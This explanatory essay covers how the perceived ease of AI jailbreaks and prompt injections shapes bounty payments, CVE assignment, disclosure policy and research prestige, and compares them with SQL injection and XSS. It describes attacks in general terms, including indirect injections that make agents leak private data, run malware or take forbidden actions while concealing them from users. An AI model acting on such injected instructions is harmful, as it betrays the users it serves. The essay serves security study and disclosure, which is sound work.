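# How the perceived triviality of AI exploits shapes disclosure, bounties and research prestige

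## What a low-skill AI exploit is and who judges it

An exploit is a way of making a computer system do something its owner wanted to prevent. Exploits against ordinary software usually require code and some knowledge of how the program works, but many exploits against AI systems require neither. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, accepts instructions in everyday language, so an attacker can sometimes succeed by writing a few well-chosen sentences. A low-skill exploit is one that a person without specialist training can carry out, however much harm it does.

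Some security professionals regard such attacks as too easy to count as real findings. Their opinion matters only if it influences the people who rate flaws, pay for them, catalogue them or review papers about them. Those people may also reject a simple flaw for reasons unrelated to its simplicity, and the main difficulty is telling which kind of reason led to a rejection.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

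A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should block. A harmless example is talking a chatbot into writing a rude limerick when it normally refuses to swear. A universal jailbreak works on a whole class of harmful requests instead of a single one.

Prompt injection targets applications that developers build on top of a model. The developer writes standing instructions, such as "translate whatever the user types into French", and the application sends them to the model together with the user's text. In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override the developer's. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of a translation app that returns a joke phrase instead of a translation.

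In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or other content that the model reads while working for someone else. Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* describes a mild case in which 17 papers contained hidden text telling any AI reviewer to be positive about them.

All of these attacks exploit the same weakness. The US standards agency NIST (2025) explains in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that a language model receives data and instructions through one channel, so text that should only be data can act as a command. The user is the attacker in a direct attack but often the victim in an indirect one, where the attacker is a third party and the user may only have asked for a summary of an inbox.

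The terms are disputed. NIST classes a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection", objects to people using that term for jailbreaks. His definitions, copied in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, depend on whether an application combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text. If it doesn't, the attack is on the model's own safety filters and is not prompt injection. The choice of label affects any count of reports or policies. When Piao, Li and Woods (2025) coded AI companies' disclosure policies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, they found that the policies accepted such reports in 10 of 14 mentions of prompt injection and 3 of 11 mentions of jailbreaking.

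### Bounties, policies and the public catalogue

A vulnerability disclosure policy sets a company's rules for outsiders who report flaws and may offer them some legal protection. A bug bounty adds payment for valid reports. The scope of either one lists the products and kinds of flaw that the company will consider, and triage is the first assessment of whether a report is valid, new and serious. Of the 264 AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined, 40% ran a bounty, about 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, 36% had no public reporting channel, and the rest offered little more than a contact address.

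Many vendors run their bounties through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd. According to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), the vendor usually sets the scope and the bounty amounts, while the platform sets rules about who may submit and what a submission must contain.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability a number, so that vendors, customers and newspapers can all refer to the same one. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation authorised to assign these numbers. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), many CNAs are suppliers who number the vulnerabilities in their own products.

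"Vulnerability" is a narrower term than "flaw". For the CVE Program, a vulnerability involves a breach of security policy or harm to a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of any policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. The rude limerick is plainly a flaw by this definition. Whether it is also a vulnerability is debatable, but the answer does not depend on how hard the jailbreak was to devise.

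### Four meanings of "trivial"

A person who calls an AI exploit trivial may mean any of four things:

- It was easy to find.
- It is easy to carry out once someone knows about it.
- Its effect is small.
- It adds little to what researchers already know.

Security practice already assesses most of these separately. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, rates risk using separate scores for ease of discovery, ease of exploit, how widely attackers know of the weakness, and impact. An easier attack gets a higher likelihood score, which raises the risk. No score measures intellectual novelty, which matters a great deal to a journal but doesn't help a company decide what to fix first.

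Suppose a dental clinic has an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can send replies. A patient with no technical training adds one sentence to an appointment request, and the assistant replies with the next day's full patient list, including the reason for each visit. The patient found the flaw on the first try, and anyone who can write an email could repeat it. Researchers have described attacks of this type since 2023, so they would learn little from this one. The flaw is still serious because it lets strangers read private medical information.

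Now suppose that the clinic's assistant can read email but not send it. The same sentence produces only an odd summary on the receptionist's screen. The attack is as easy as before but has almost no effect. The bounty hunter Joseph Thacker bases an argument on this kind of difference in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*. Thacker estimates that in about 95% of cases the true vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after an injection, and that the injection is only the means of delivery. The percentage is one practitioner's impression, but the reasoning explains how two experts can disagree about whether the same sentence matters.

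Theorists can also assume that low-skill exploits do little harm. Oyama and colleagues use Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang's economic model of bounties, which assumes that severe bugs take non-expert researchers too much effort to find, so they look only for minor ones. That may be a fair simplification for conventional software, but AI systems provide counterexamples. One is the hypothetical patient at the clinic, and a real one is the researcher Johann Rehberger's attack on a demonstration of Claude that could operate a computer. Willison (2024) described the attack as "pretty much the simplest thing that can possibly work", and a web page with one plain request was enough to make the system download and run malware.

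### From discovery to publication

The finder makes the first decision, which is whether to tell anyone. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, distinguishes the finder from the reporter, who notifies the vendor, since they may be different people. In the model that Oyama and colleagues use, a researcher takes part when the expected reward covers the costs. In simplified form, the condition is

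$$P\,(p + r) - e \;\geq\; c_f$$

where $P$ is the chance of being first to report a flaw, $p$ is the bounty, $r$ is the gain in reputation, $e$ is the cost of the search, and $c_f$ is the cost of taking part, such as the time needed to prepare a demonstration. A low opinion of simple flaws would reduce $r$, and perhaps $p$. Ease has effects of its own, though. It lowers $e$, which encourages reporting, and it lowers $P$, because other people are likely to find the same thing.

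Finders also want reporting to be quick. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found that reporters wanted simple forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on. Existing forms ranged from 7 fields for OpenAI's bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Someone who stumbled on a flaw in a minute may not bother to report it if the form is long.

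A triager, who works for the vendor or the platform, reads the report next. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes triage as the main point of control, where analysts check that the flaw is exploitable, assess its impact and remove duplicates. They want proof, and GitHub told researchers in *Raising the bar* (May 2026) to send a working demonstration of real impact, check the scope first and keep the report short. The triager or a colleague then rates the severity, often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.

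The vendor's program manager decides whether to accept a report, and wants one that is in scope, hasn't been submitted before and identifies something the company can fix. Reports can be rejected for reasons that have little to do with how easy the exploit was. GitHub regards a prompt injection as the user's responsibility if the user chose to feed the malicious content to an AI tool. Thacker complains that managers close separate bugs as duplicates because each report contains the words "prompt injection", which costs hunters money. A manager can also mark a report "informative", which means acknowledging it without paying a bounty.

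Once a program has accepted a report, the severity rating may almost entirely determine the payment. GitHub's *Next chapter* sets fixed payments for reports from 27 July 2026 onward: $250 for a low-severity flaw in the public program, $2,000 for medium, $5,000 for high and $10,000 for critical. If a triager rated a high-severity flaw as low because they disliked easy attacks, the finder would lose $4,750, and the bias would not be visible in the payment table.

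A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), often the vendor itself, decides whether a finding gets a public CVE record. It needs to see a security impact, and the CVE Program gives the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign a number. Academic papers are judged by conference and journal reviewers, who have no product to protect and want a paper to be sound, significant and new. A researcher can submit to them without the vendor's approval, or skip review and post the finding online.

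These decisions affect one another. A flaw that a vendor has put out of scope will probably earn no bounty, and if the vendor is also the CNA, the flaw may not get a CVE number either, so a single decision about scope can look like three separate judgments. The usual procedure also assumes that a flaw can be fixed. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* places remediation, ideally a software patch, between the ranking of reports and the public announcement. Some weaknesses in models have no such patch. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's policy as excluding issues that "cannot be fixed directly", which can rule out difficult attacks as well as easy ones.

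### Three claims and how to test them

People who think the field undervalues simple AI exploits make three testable claims. One is that such flaws are underreported. Good evidence for this would be finders who admit they kept a flaw to themselves because it seemed too simple to report, or a collection of working low-skill exploits that the affected vendors had never heard of. Evidence against it would be queues full of simple reports, or finders who stayed silent for some other reason. Longpre and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks end up on social media, but they explain this by saying that even experienced researchers struggle to find the right reporting channel. These posts can show that finders bypassed the vendor, but not that anyone thought the flaw was too simple to report.

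The natural way to test the claim that simple flaws are underpaid is to compare payment with harm. The claim would gain support if programs paid less for an easy attack than for a difficult one that did the same harm, or if their rules deducted money for ease. It would lose support if programs paid equally for equal harm. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programs with public reward information for AI flaws. Four paid less for them than for conventional flaws, and nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of comparable severity. They suggest that the lower rates may reflect lower perceived impact or greater ease of finding, but the price lists alone are not enough to separate the two explanations. Even a confirmed discount for ease might not amount to underpayment. Vendors can buy reports of easily found flaws cheaply because many people can supply them, so a lower price doesn't necessarily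 mean that a vendor looks down on the work.

The remaining claim is that academic venues ignore simple attacks. Reviews that accept a paper's soundness and importance but reject it because its method is simple would be strong evidence. So would a lower acceptance rate for plain-language attacks than for mathematically elaborate ones of similar effect. Prominent papers on simple attacks at leading conferences would count against the claim, but a few famous acceptances are limited evidence because outsiders seldom see the papers that reviewers rejected. A mismatch between research and real events is weaker evidence for the claim. Piao and colleagues compared disclosure policies and academic work with 320 public AI incidents, and found that researchers and vendors concentrate on technical vulnerabilities while most of the incidents concern harmful or misleading content. This could be because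 reviewers look down on easy attacks, or because security conferences regard content as another field's subject.

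## How much skill AI exploits take

People who complain that the field undervalues simple exploits assume that many AI exploits are simple. Some are, but in 2026 the difficulty depends mostly on which model the attacker targets and whether the attacker has to invent an attack or can copy one.

### The price of a reliable jailbreak

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI tried to estimate the cost of jailbreaking. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models from four companies with requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They combined 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums, into 1,500 candidate attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test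 them, picked the other 500.

Each candidate jailbreak went through three rounds of testing. It had to work on at least half of eight harmful requests in one field, then on at least half of 24 new requests, and finally on at least 75% of the full set of 72. Timm and colleagues counted a candidate that passed all three rounds as a universal jailbreak for that model and field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding the first one |
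|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, except biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, except biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The average is the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, though, and several of the 63 that worked on Grok 4.5 may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a careful attacker would spend before finding and confirming a first success. Roughly,

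$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{candidates tried} \times \text{attempts per candidate}$$

with an adjustment for near-duplicates. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and pays for a longer test, of about 100, only if it does well. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of under $300 for both of the weaker models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro that is true of the simple average but not of the more careful estimate.

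The $14,000 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a minimum estimated from failed attempts, and nobody broke either model for that amount. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, the true success rate is below about 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Timm and colleagues converted that limit into dollars, so a larger test that also found nothing would have produced a higher figure. They give the same minimum for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where random search also found nothing. The announcement describes a $58 attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field, but even the expert found no biology attack that met the 75% bar on that model.

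Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks in at least one field, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. Still, random search broke both models, so an attacker with the toolkit could have broken them without any expertise. Neither the expert's candidates nor the random ones worked on the two stronger models.

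The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they exclude the labour of building it. By the announcement's estimate, a person could find some of its parts in about fifteen minutes of searching. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which cost more but can work better against well-defended models. They did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Their automated graders missed about 24% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers recognised, so the true counts may be higher.

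A newer version of a model isn't necessarily harder to break. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall. F5 Labs' *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security in August and Grok 4.5 last. F5 sells AI security products, so it has an interest in the subject, but its ranking agrees with FAR.AI's. Grok's score on F5's measure has since risen sharply, from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 in July (F5 Labs, 2026) to 93.31 for Grok 4.7, which F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* later listed in third place, just ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.

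For the models of November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. For chemical weapons it is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The biological figures are a little higher, at 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. One harmful answer is a much lower bar than a universal jailbreak, and persistence helps. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 5.7% chance each time would have about an even chance of at least one success after 12 tries:

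$$1 - (1 - 0.057)^{12} \approx 0.51$$

At a 1.4% success rate, an attack would take about 50 tries if each try were independent. Real tries are not, since a person learns from failures and a model may resist every version of the same idea, but the estimate shows why a low success rate does not by itself mean an attack takes much effort.

### Who succeeds in open competitions

Competitions give a better idea of what members of the public can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a 2025 contest in attacking AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending email or changing files. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in attacking agents with hidden instructions. Gray Swan, the company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, held a contest called Hazard Hunt from 16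 to 27 November 2026.

| Competition | Entrants | Attempts | Successes | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on agents, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 3.4% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 4,508 | 5.7 million | 157,308 | 2.8% |

The rates look alike, but the contests used different models, goals and ways of counting, so they are not evidence that security stood still.

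Most people who entered Hazard Hunt never broke a model. Gray Swan counts 1,179 entrants (26%) with at least one success, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others probably sent a few messages and left, but they had all been interested enough to sign up for a hacking contest.

Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results of the indirect injection contest. They identified five groups of almost identical attack texts that worked across several scenarios and models. In four of these groups, a single person had written every text. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues say the entrants had varying levels of red-teaming experience, which doesn't show whether the most successful were security professionals or patient hobbyists.

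Success rates also varied by target, from about 1 attempt in 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1 in 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. To succeed, an entrant usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to its user. The organisers made this easier by letting entrants read the agent's conversation before writing the attack, which a stranger emailing somebody else's assistant could not normally do.

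### People against automated attackers

Human skill would matter less if a program could find the same attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested this in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks got through, but they had usually tested with fixed lists of old attacks or weak general-purpose search programs. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. MetaSecAlign, for example, had let through 2% of the attacks on a standard list but let through 96% of the tailored ones.

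They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the humans succeeded in every case and an automated search in 69%. A success by any participant counted for the whole group, so the human score doesn't show how a typical entrant would do alone.

In earlier research on fooling image classifiers, simple programs that needed little computation did far better than people. Language models proved harder to attack automatically. Nasr and colleagues point out that GCG, a well-known automated method, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to produce one short string of text. They write that expert humans routinely do better through creative trial and error.

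Writing an attack in ordinary sentences can therefore take skill that programs struggled to match, so the absence of code is poor evidence that the attack was easy to find. However, the comparison dates from October 2025, and automated attackers can now use much better models. Nasr and colleagues also allowed themselves large computing budgets, because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how little computing it would take.

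### Discovering an attack and reusing it

An attack that only an expert could find may take little skill to use. A team might need weeks to develop a universal jailbreak, but the result is often text that anyone can paste into a chat window once somebody publishes it.

Suppose three experts work full-time for four weeks on a universal jailbreak. At $100 an hour, their 480 hours cost $48,000. One of them posts the text online, and each person who uses it spends ten minutes finding and pasting it, which we can value at $5. With $n$ users, the average cost per user is

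$$C(n) = \frac{48{,}000}{n} + 5$$

| Users | Average cost per user |
|---|---|
| 1 | $48,005 |
| 100 | $485 |
| 10,000 | $9.80 |

A newcomer pays only $5 in every row after the first, because the experts have already done the expensive part.

Now suppose the developer blocks the published text. Somebody spends two days, worth $1,600, on a new version that gets past the block, and 400 people copy it, at an average cost of $9 per user. The block still helped, since nobody could use the attack for $5 until the new version appeared, and the next block may be harder to get around. But nobody had to repeat the original four weeks of work.

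Copying real attacks is less reliable. Timm and colleagues adapted most of their building blocks instead of using public prompts word for word, because they expected developers to have blocked the widely circulated ones. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their contest, many failed even against the model they had originally worked on.

Attacks that beat a strong model transferred well to weaker ones. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model in the contest. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Somebody who puts in the effort to defeat a well-defended model may therefore be able to attack many others with little extra work.

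Software can make exploits even easier to reuse. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) used a separate AI model to reword harmful requests automatically. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time across the 31 models tested, and the reworded ones about 55%. Anthropic's models were the most resistant, with reworded requests succeeding 16.73% of the time. The rewording procedure took research to devise but takes almost no effort to apply to another request.

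Someone who reads a report of a finished attack sees how easy it is to reuse, and may conclude that it was also easy to find. The effort of reusing an attack and the effort of discovering it matter for different decisions. A vendor deciding how urgently to respond should look at the effort of reuse, since that is what the next attacker will need, while the finder's labour depends on how hard the attack was to discover. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, published in July 2026, has criteria for both ease of use and discoverability.

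### Cheap and expensive targets

Indirect injection against agents has been one of the easier attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a success rate of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. The difference was greatest when the attacker wanted the agent to take a forbidden action, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct ones 4.2%. These percentages must be based on a narrower count of attempts than the 1.8 million in the table above, because that count would give a much lower overall rate. With ten tries per target, a selected set of the contest's attacks came close to a 100% success rate on most models.

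Agents built on inexpensive models can cost very little to attack. gentic.news, a technology news site, reported on a benchmark that measured how much an automated attacker spent trying to exploit agents running on six budget models. The cost was $0.52 for Grok 4.1 Fast, under $1 for three others, $1.15 for GPT-5.4 Nano and $10.21 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the attacker was automated, the person running it would not have needed to come up with clever wording.

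A stronger model can make the same kind of attack difficult. Willison describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI assistant and trick it into revealing a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit rules about instructions that arrived by email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody got the secret. If those attempts were typical, the true success rate was probably below 0.05%. But people averaged only three attempts each, and the contest had a single goal, so a determined expert might have done better.

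The hypothetical dental patient who obtained a clinic's patient list with one sentence would therefore have had a fair chance against a cheap, poorly protected assistant and a very small chance against Irarrázaval's. But an attacker can automate many attempts. At the 0.5% attack success rate that Dziemian and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.5, 1,000 malicious emails would produce about five successes, and sending them costs almost nothing.

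## How security researchers came to rank some flaws above others

Security researchers ranked flaws by the skill they required long before anyone attacked a language model. In the 2000s, attacks on a program's memory earned more respect than attacks on websites, although some website attacks could also give an intruder control of a computer.

### Skill, understanding and credit

The classic memory attack is the buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input, such as a person's name, and the attacker sends something longer. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who has planned it carefully can make the program run new instructions. This usually takes some knowledge of C, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and of assembly, which is close to the processor's own instructions. Trying the default password printed in a router's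 manual requires no such knowledge, and neither does social engineering, which means getting in by deceiving a person, such as by phoning an employee and pretending to be from the IT department.

Hackers argued openly about the ranking. In *Script Kiddies*, the web hacker pdp (2008) objected to the term, an insult for people who break into computers with other people's tools. pdp called the security scene prejudiced: "if you are not part of ASM/C group you are out of it" (ASM is assembly). pdp compared toolmakers to swordsmiths and thought that people who fight well with the swords deserve credit too. One commenter replied that a hacker does need assembly. Others said that understanding matters, because a script kiddie runs a tool without knowing what it does. A blog's readers are a poor sample of a profession, but pdp and the critics were at least arguing about the same ranking.

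Academic research also describes hackers as valuing skill. The Honeynet Project's *The Social Dynamics of Hacking* depicts hackers as a pyramid, with unskilled "script kiddies" at the bottom and people who adapt existing tools in the middle. Kevin Steinmetz, who published an ethnography of hackers in 2015, told Kansas State University that hacking is more about the process than the outcome, and that people who want only the outcome may not count as hackers. By that standard, guessing a default password would earn little respect, even if it exposed a hospital's records.

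Hackers gain standing from their skill only if other people hear about it. *Wearing Many Hats*, by Goerzen and Coleman, uses dozens of interviews and archival records to trace how the hackers of the 1990s became professionals, largely by publishing the vulnerabilities they found. Bugtraq, a public mailing list that Scott Chasin started in November 1993, was an important place to publish them. *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman's abridged version of the history, describes hackers who wanted to "advance the state of the art", an aim that favours a new technique over another example of an old one. As security jobs appeared, some hackers gave up their pseudonyms so that employers could connect them with their discoveries. The economist Wachs (2022) describes a published bug report as both a mark of prestige and proof of skill to employers. In Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker*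 (2026), 48% of the hackers surveyed said hacking had helped them get a job.

Bounties added money as a reason to look for flaws. *Bounty Everything*, by Ellis and Stevens, draws on interviews with hackers in bounty programs and describes their work as piecework, paid by the bug on widely varying terms and without the security of a staff job. Someone who lives on such payments may care more about a quick $500 than about admiration. A survey of 159 bug hunters supports this. Rewards and learning were the most important benefits, and reputation was one of the least important motivators. The prestige ranking may therefore influence people who want a security career more than it influences people who already earn money from bounties.

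### SQL injection

Many websites keep their information in a database and retrieve it with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a page lets visitors look up a name by phone number. The developer writes a command with a gap, roughly "find the name that goes with phone number ___", and the program fills the gap with whatever the visitor types. In an attack called SQL injection, the visitor types a number followed by a second command, and a badly written page may send both to the database, which runs them.

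An early public account of SQL injection appeared in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on 25 December 1998, in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* by rain.forest.puppy (1998). eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013) identifies the author as Jeff Forristal. Forristal evidently shared some of the usual contempt for easy work. He starts the article by passing over a whole group of web servers because they were too easy to attack, and writes that it is "much more fun to find the needle in the haystack".

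Forristal then explained that Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 would accept several commands at once. One type of web page protected text entries by changing the quotation marks in them, but this left numbers unprotected, because they have no quotation marks around them. Another type had no automatic protection. The intruder didn't need a password for the database, because the page had already logged in. More complicated pages made the attack tricky, and Forristal told readers to think of it "like writing a buffer overflow", which suggests that hackers of the time judged difficulty by comparison with buffer overflows.

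A colleague of Forristal's had reported the problem to Microsoft. According to the article, Microsoft replied that it was not a problem and that nobody needed to do anything to stop it, which Forristal found hilarious.

Microsoft may have replied this way because running several commands together was a feature of the database, and the unsafe gap was in code that website developers had written. Forristal gives no reason for the reply, so it need not have reflected contempt for a simple attack. Microsoft also rejected findings on grounds other than simplicity. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a tool that copied scrambled passwords out of Windows NT, and Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw because the attacker needed administrator access first. Goerzen and Coleman's interviewees remembered Microsoft stonewalling critics in general.

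SQL injection gained standing over the next few years as people demonstrated what it could do. *NT ODBC Remote Compromise*, by Astley and Rain Forest Puppy, showed that database commands could lead to full control of a Windows server when combined with two other weaknesses. In February 2000 Forristal used SQL injection against PacketStorm, a site for security professionals, and described the attack in *How I hacked PacketStorm* (2000), written under the name rain forest puppy. A year later Litchfield presented *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages* at Black Hat, a major industry conference. Litchfield explained how an attacker could use a site's error messages to work out the structure of its database, and blamed the problem on developers who had never heard of it.

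Criminals eventually made the harm from SQL injection obvious. Automated attacks reportedly compromised more than half a million websites, and an entry about them in the Pwnie Awards, which security researchers give for the year's best and worst work, credited the 1998 discovery. By 2013, eSecurity Planet was calling SQL injection one of the internet's top vulnerabilities, and Forristal was chief technology officer of a security company.

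SQL injection had not become harder in the meantime. MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE*, by Steve Christey and Robert Martin (May 2007), notes that the most basic test for it is a single quotation mark. But the evidence of harm had changed, and so had the audience. Vendors had also become more receptive to outside researchers generally. Goerzen and Coleman describe years of public attacks on Microsoft's security, after which Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority in 2002 and Microsoft began to hire its critics. SQL injection probably benefited from that change as well as from the evidence of the harm it caused.

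### Cross-site scripting

In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets a website to deliver a small program to another visitor's browser, which runs it as if it were the site's own code. A harmless example is a forum comment that makes a greeting pop up for everyone who reads it. A malicious version can take actions on the site in the reader's name.

The pop-up greeting is also the usual test, so beginners could quickly check a lot of software for XSS. In its analysis, MITRE disputes a "popular opinion" that XSS is easy to prevent, pointing out that it has many subtle variants. Experts still had some reason to be unimpressed by the reports. Until early 2006, a flaw in PHP, a language for building websites, caused XSS in many applications, and many researchers reported the visible symptom without looking for the cause. In Dark Reading's *Hot New OS Flaw*, the researcher Thomas Ptacek says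 it is hard to think of anything easier to test for than a flaw you can check from a browser's address bar. Ptacek was objecting to the use of raw counts to judge security, not claiming that such flaws are harmless.

In October 2005 the Samy worm used XSS to spread through the social network MySpace, reaching over a million profiles in about a day. It showed that a flaw many people tested for with a pop-up could affect a very large site. But the worm cannot explain most of the growth in XSS reports. The CVE catalogue has 89 XSS records for 2003, 278 for 2004, 728 for 2005 and 1,282 for 2006. The number had already tripled in 2004, and three-quarters of 2005 had passed when the worm appeared. XSS had been the second most common type of flaw in the catalogue since 2002. MITRE attributes the rise of web flaws to simple tests, a large supply of badly written free software and growing interest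 among people who deface websites, and doesn't mention the worm.

Bounty payments are better evidence of acceptance than the number of reports, because a company has to decide that a flaw is worth paying for. One bounty hunter's payment list, on a blog run by Searchlight Cyber, includes $500 in February 2020 for a "blind" XSS, in which the attacker's program runs on a screen the attacker can't see, and $3,000 later that month for gaining access to a company's secrets. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2019) gives $3,384 as the average bounty for a critical flaw. By then at least one company would pay for XSS, but one payment can't establish a usual price, and the XSS bounty could easily have been lower because the flaw did less harm.

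### Easy flaws and obscure software

Christey and Martin's analysis covers 18,809 vulnerabilities that became public between 2001 and 2006. It includes a separate count of the flaws in advisories from operating system makers such as Microsoft, Apple and Red Hat. Operating systems are difficult to write and have many users, so this count gives a rough idea of which flaws researchers found in important software.

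| Type of flaw | Records in 2001 | Records in 2006 | Share of all 2006 records | 2006 records in operating system advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 31 | 1,282 | 18.5% | 54 |
| SQL injection | 6 | 944 | 13.6% | 21 |
| PHP remote file inclusion | 1 | 913 | 13.1% | 2 |
| Buffer overflow | 279 | 541 | 7.8% | 209 |
| Integer overflow | 1 | 82 | 1.2% | 61 |
| Default or hard-coded password | 16 | 25 | 0.4% | 6 |

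In remote file inclusion, a website loads and runs a file from the attacker's server. An integer overflow happens when a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it, and often leads to a buffer overflow.

About 74% of the integer overflows in 2006 were in the operating system advisories, compared with 4% of the XSS flaws and 0.2% of the file inclusions. MITRE suggests that expert researchers were becoming interested in integer overflows and tended to examine widely used software. Beginners were testing what it calls "fish-in-a-barrel" applications, which were often unfinished and might have few users or none. Researchers may therefore have respected integer overflows more than XSS partly because the affected software was more important. When two flaws differ in both difficulty and number of potential victims, we can't tell from their reputations which difference mattered.

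File inclusion is a good test of the ranking because it could be dismissed as a beginner's flaw but was dangerous. It let an intruder run any program on the server, and in Dark Reading's *Beware of the Quiet Ones*, Christey calls it "extremely powerful and easy to use". MITRE connects its sudden rise, from 96 records in 2005 to 913 in 2006, with criminals who were assembling networks of hijacked web servers.

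Three easy flaws made up 45% of the catalogue's records for 2006, so it did not exclude flaws for being easy. Cross-site request forgery, in which one website makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted command to another, was seriously underrepresented. It accounted for only 5 records that year, although several web security experts were regularly finding it in paid work. MITRE notes that it was hard to detect automatically and concludes that other researchers were not looking for it.

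Some other lists did leave out simple flaws. Christey (2006), in *Open Letter on the Interpretation of "Vulnerability Statistics"*, recalls that Neohapsis, which published summaries of new vulnerabilities, had decided to omit most flaws in PHP applications if the product was obscure or the attack would not work in a typical installation. Both criteria concerned who could be harmed. Neohapsis had no stated rule against easy discoveries, although its policy must have excluded many of them.

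CVE covered software that people distribute, so it left out flaws in the custom code of a single website, where much SQL injection and XSS occurs. It also had no category for social engineering, so someone who talked a receptionist into revealing a password could not get a CVE number for it. Christey (2007), in *IBM ISS 2006 Threat Review*, points out that vulnerability databases got better every year at finding reports, which exaggerates the growth somewhat.

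### "Grep and gripe"

Programmers use a tool called grep to search files for text. In the 2000s some people searched the code of free web applications for suspicious-looking lines and reported each match as a vulnerability, often without running the software. Christey (2007), in *Disclosure*, called this "grep and gripe".

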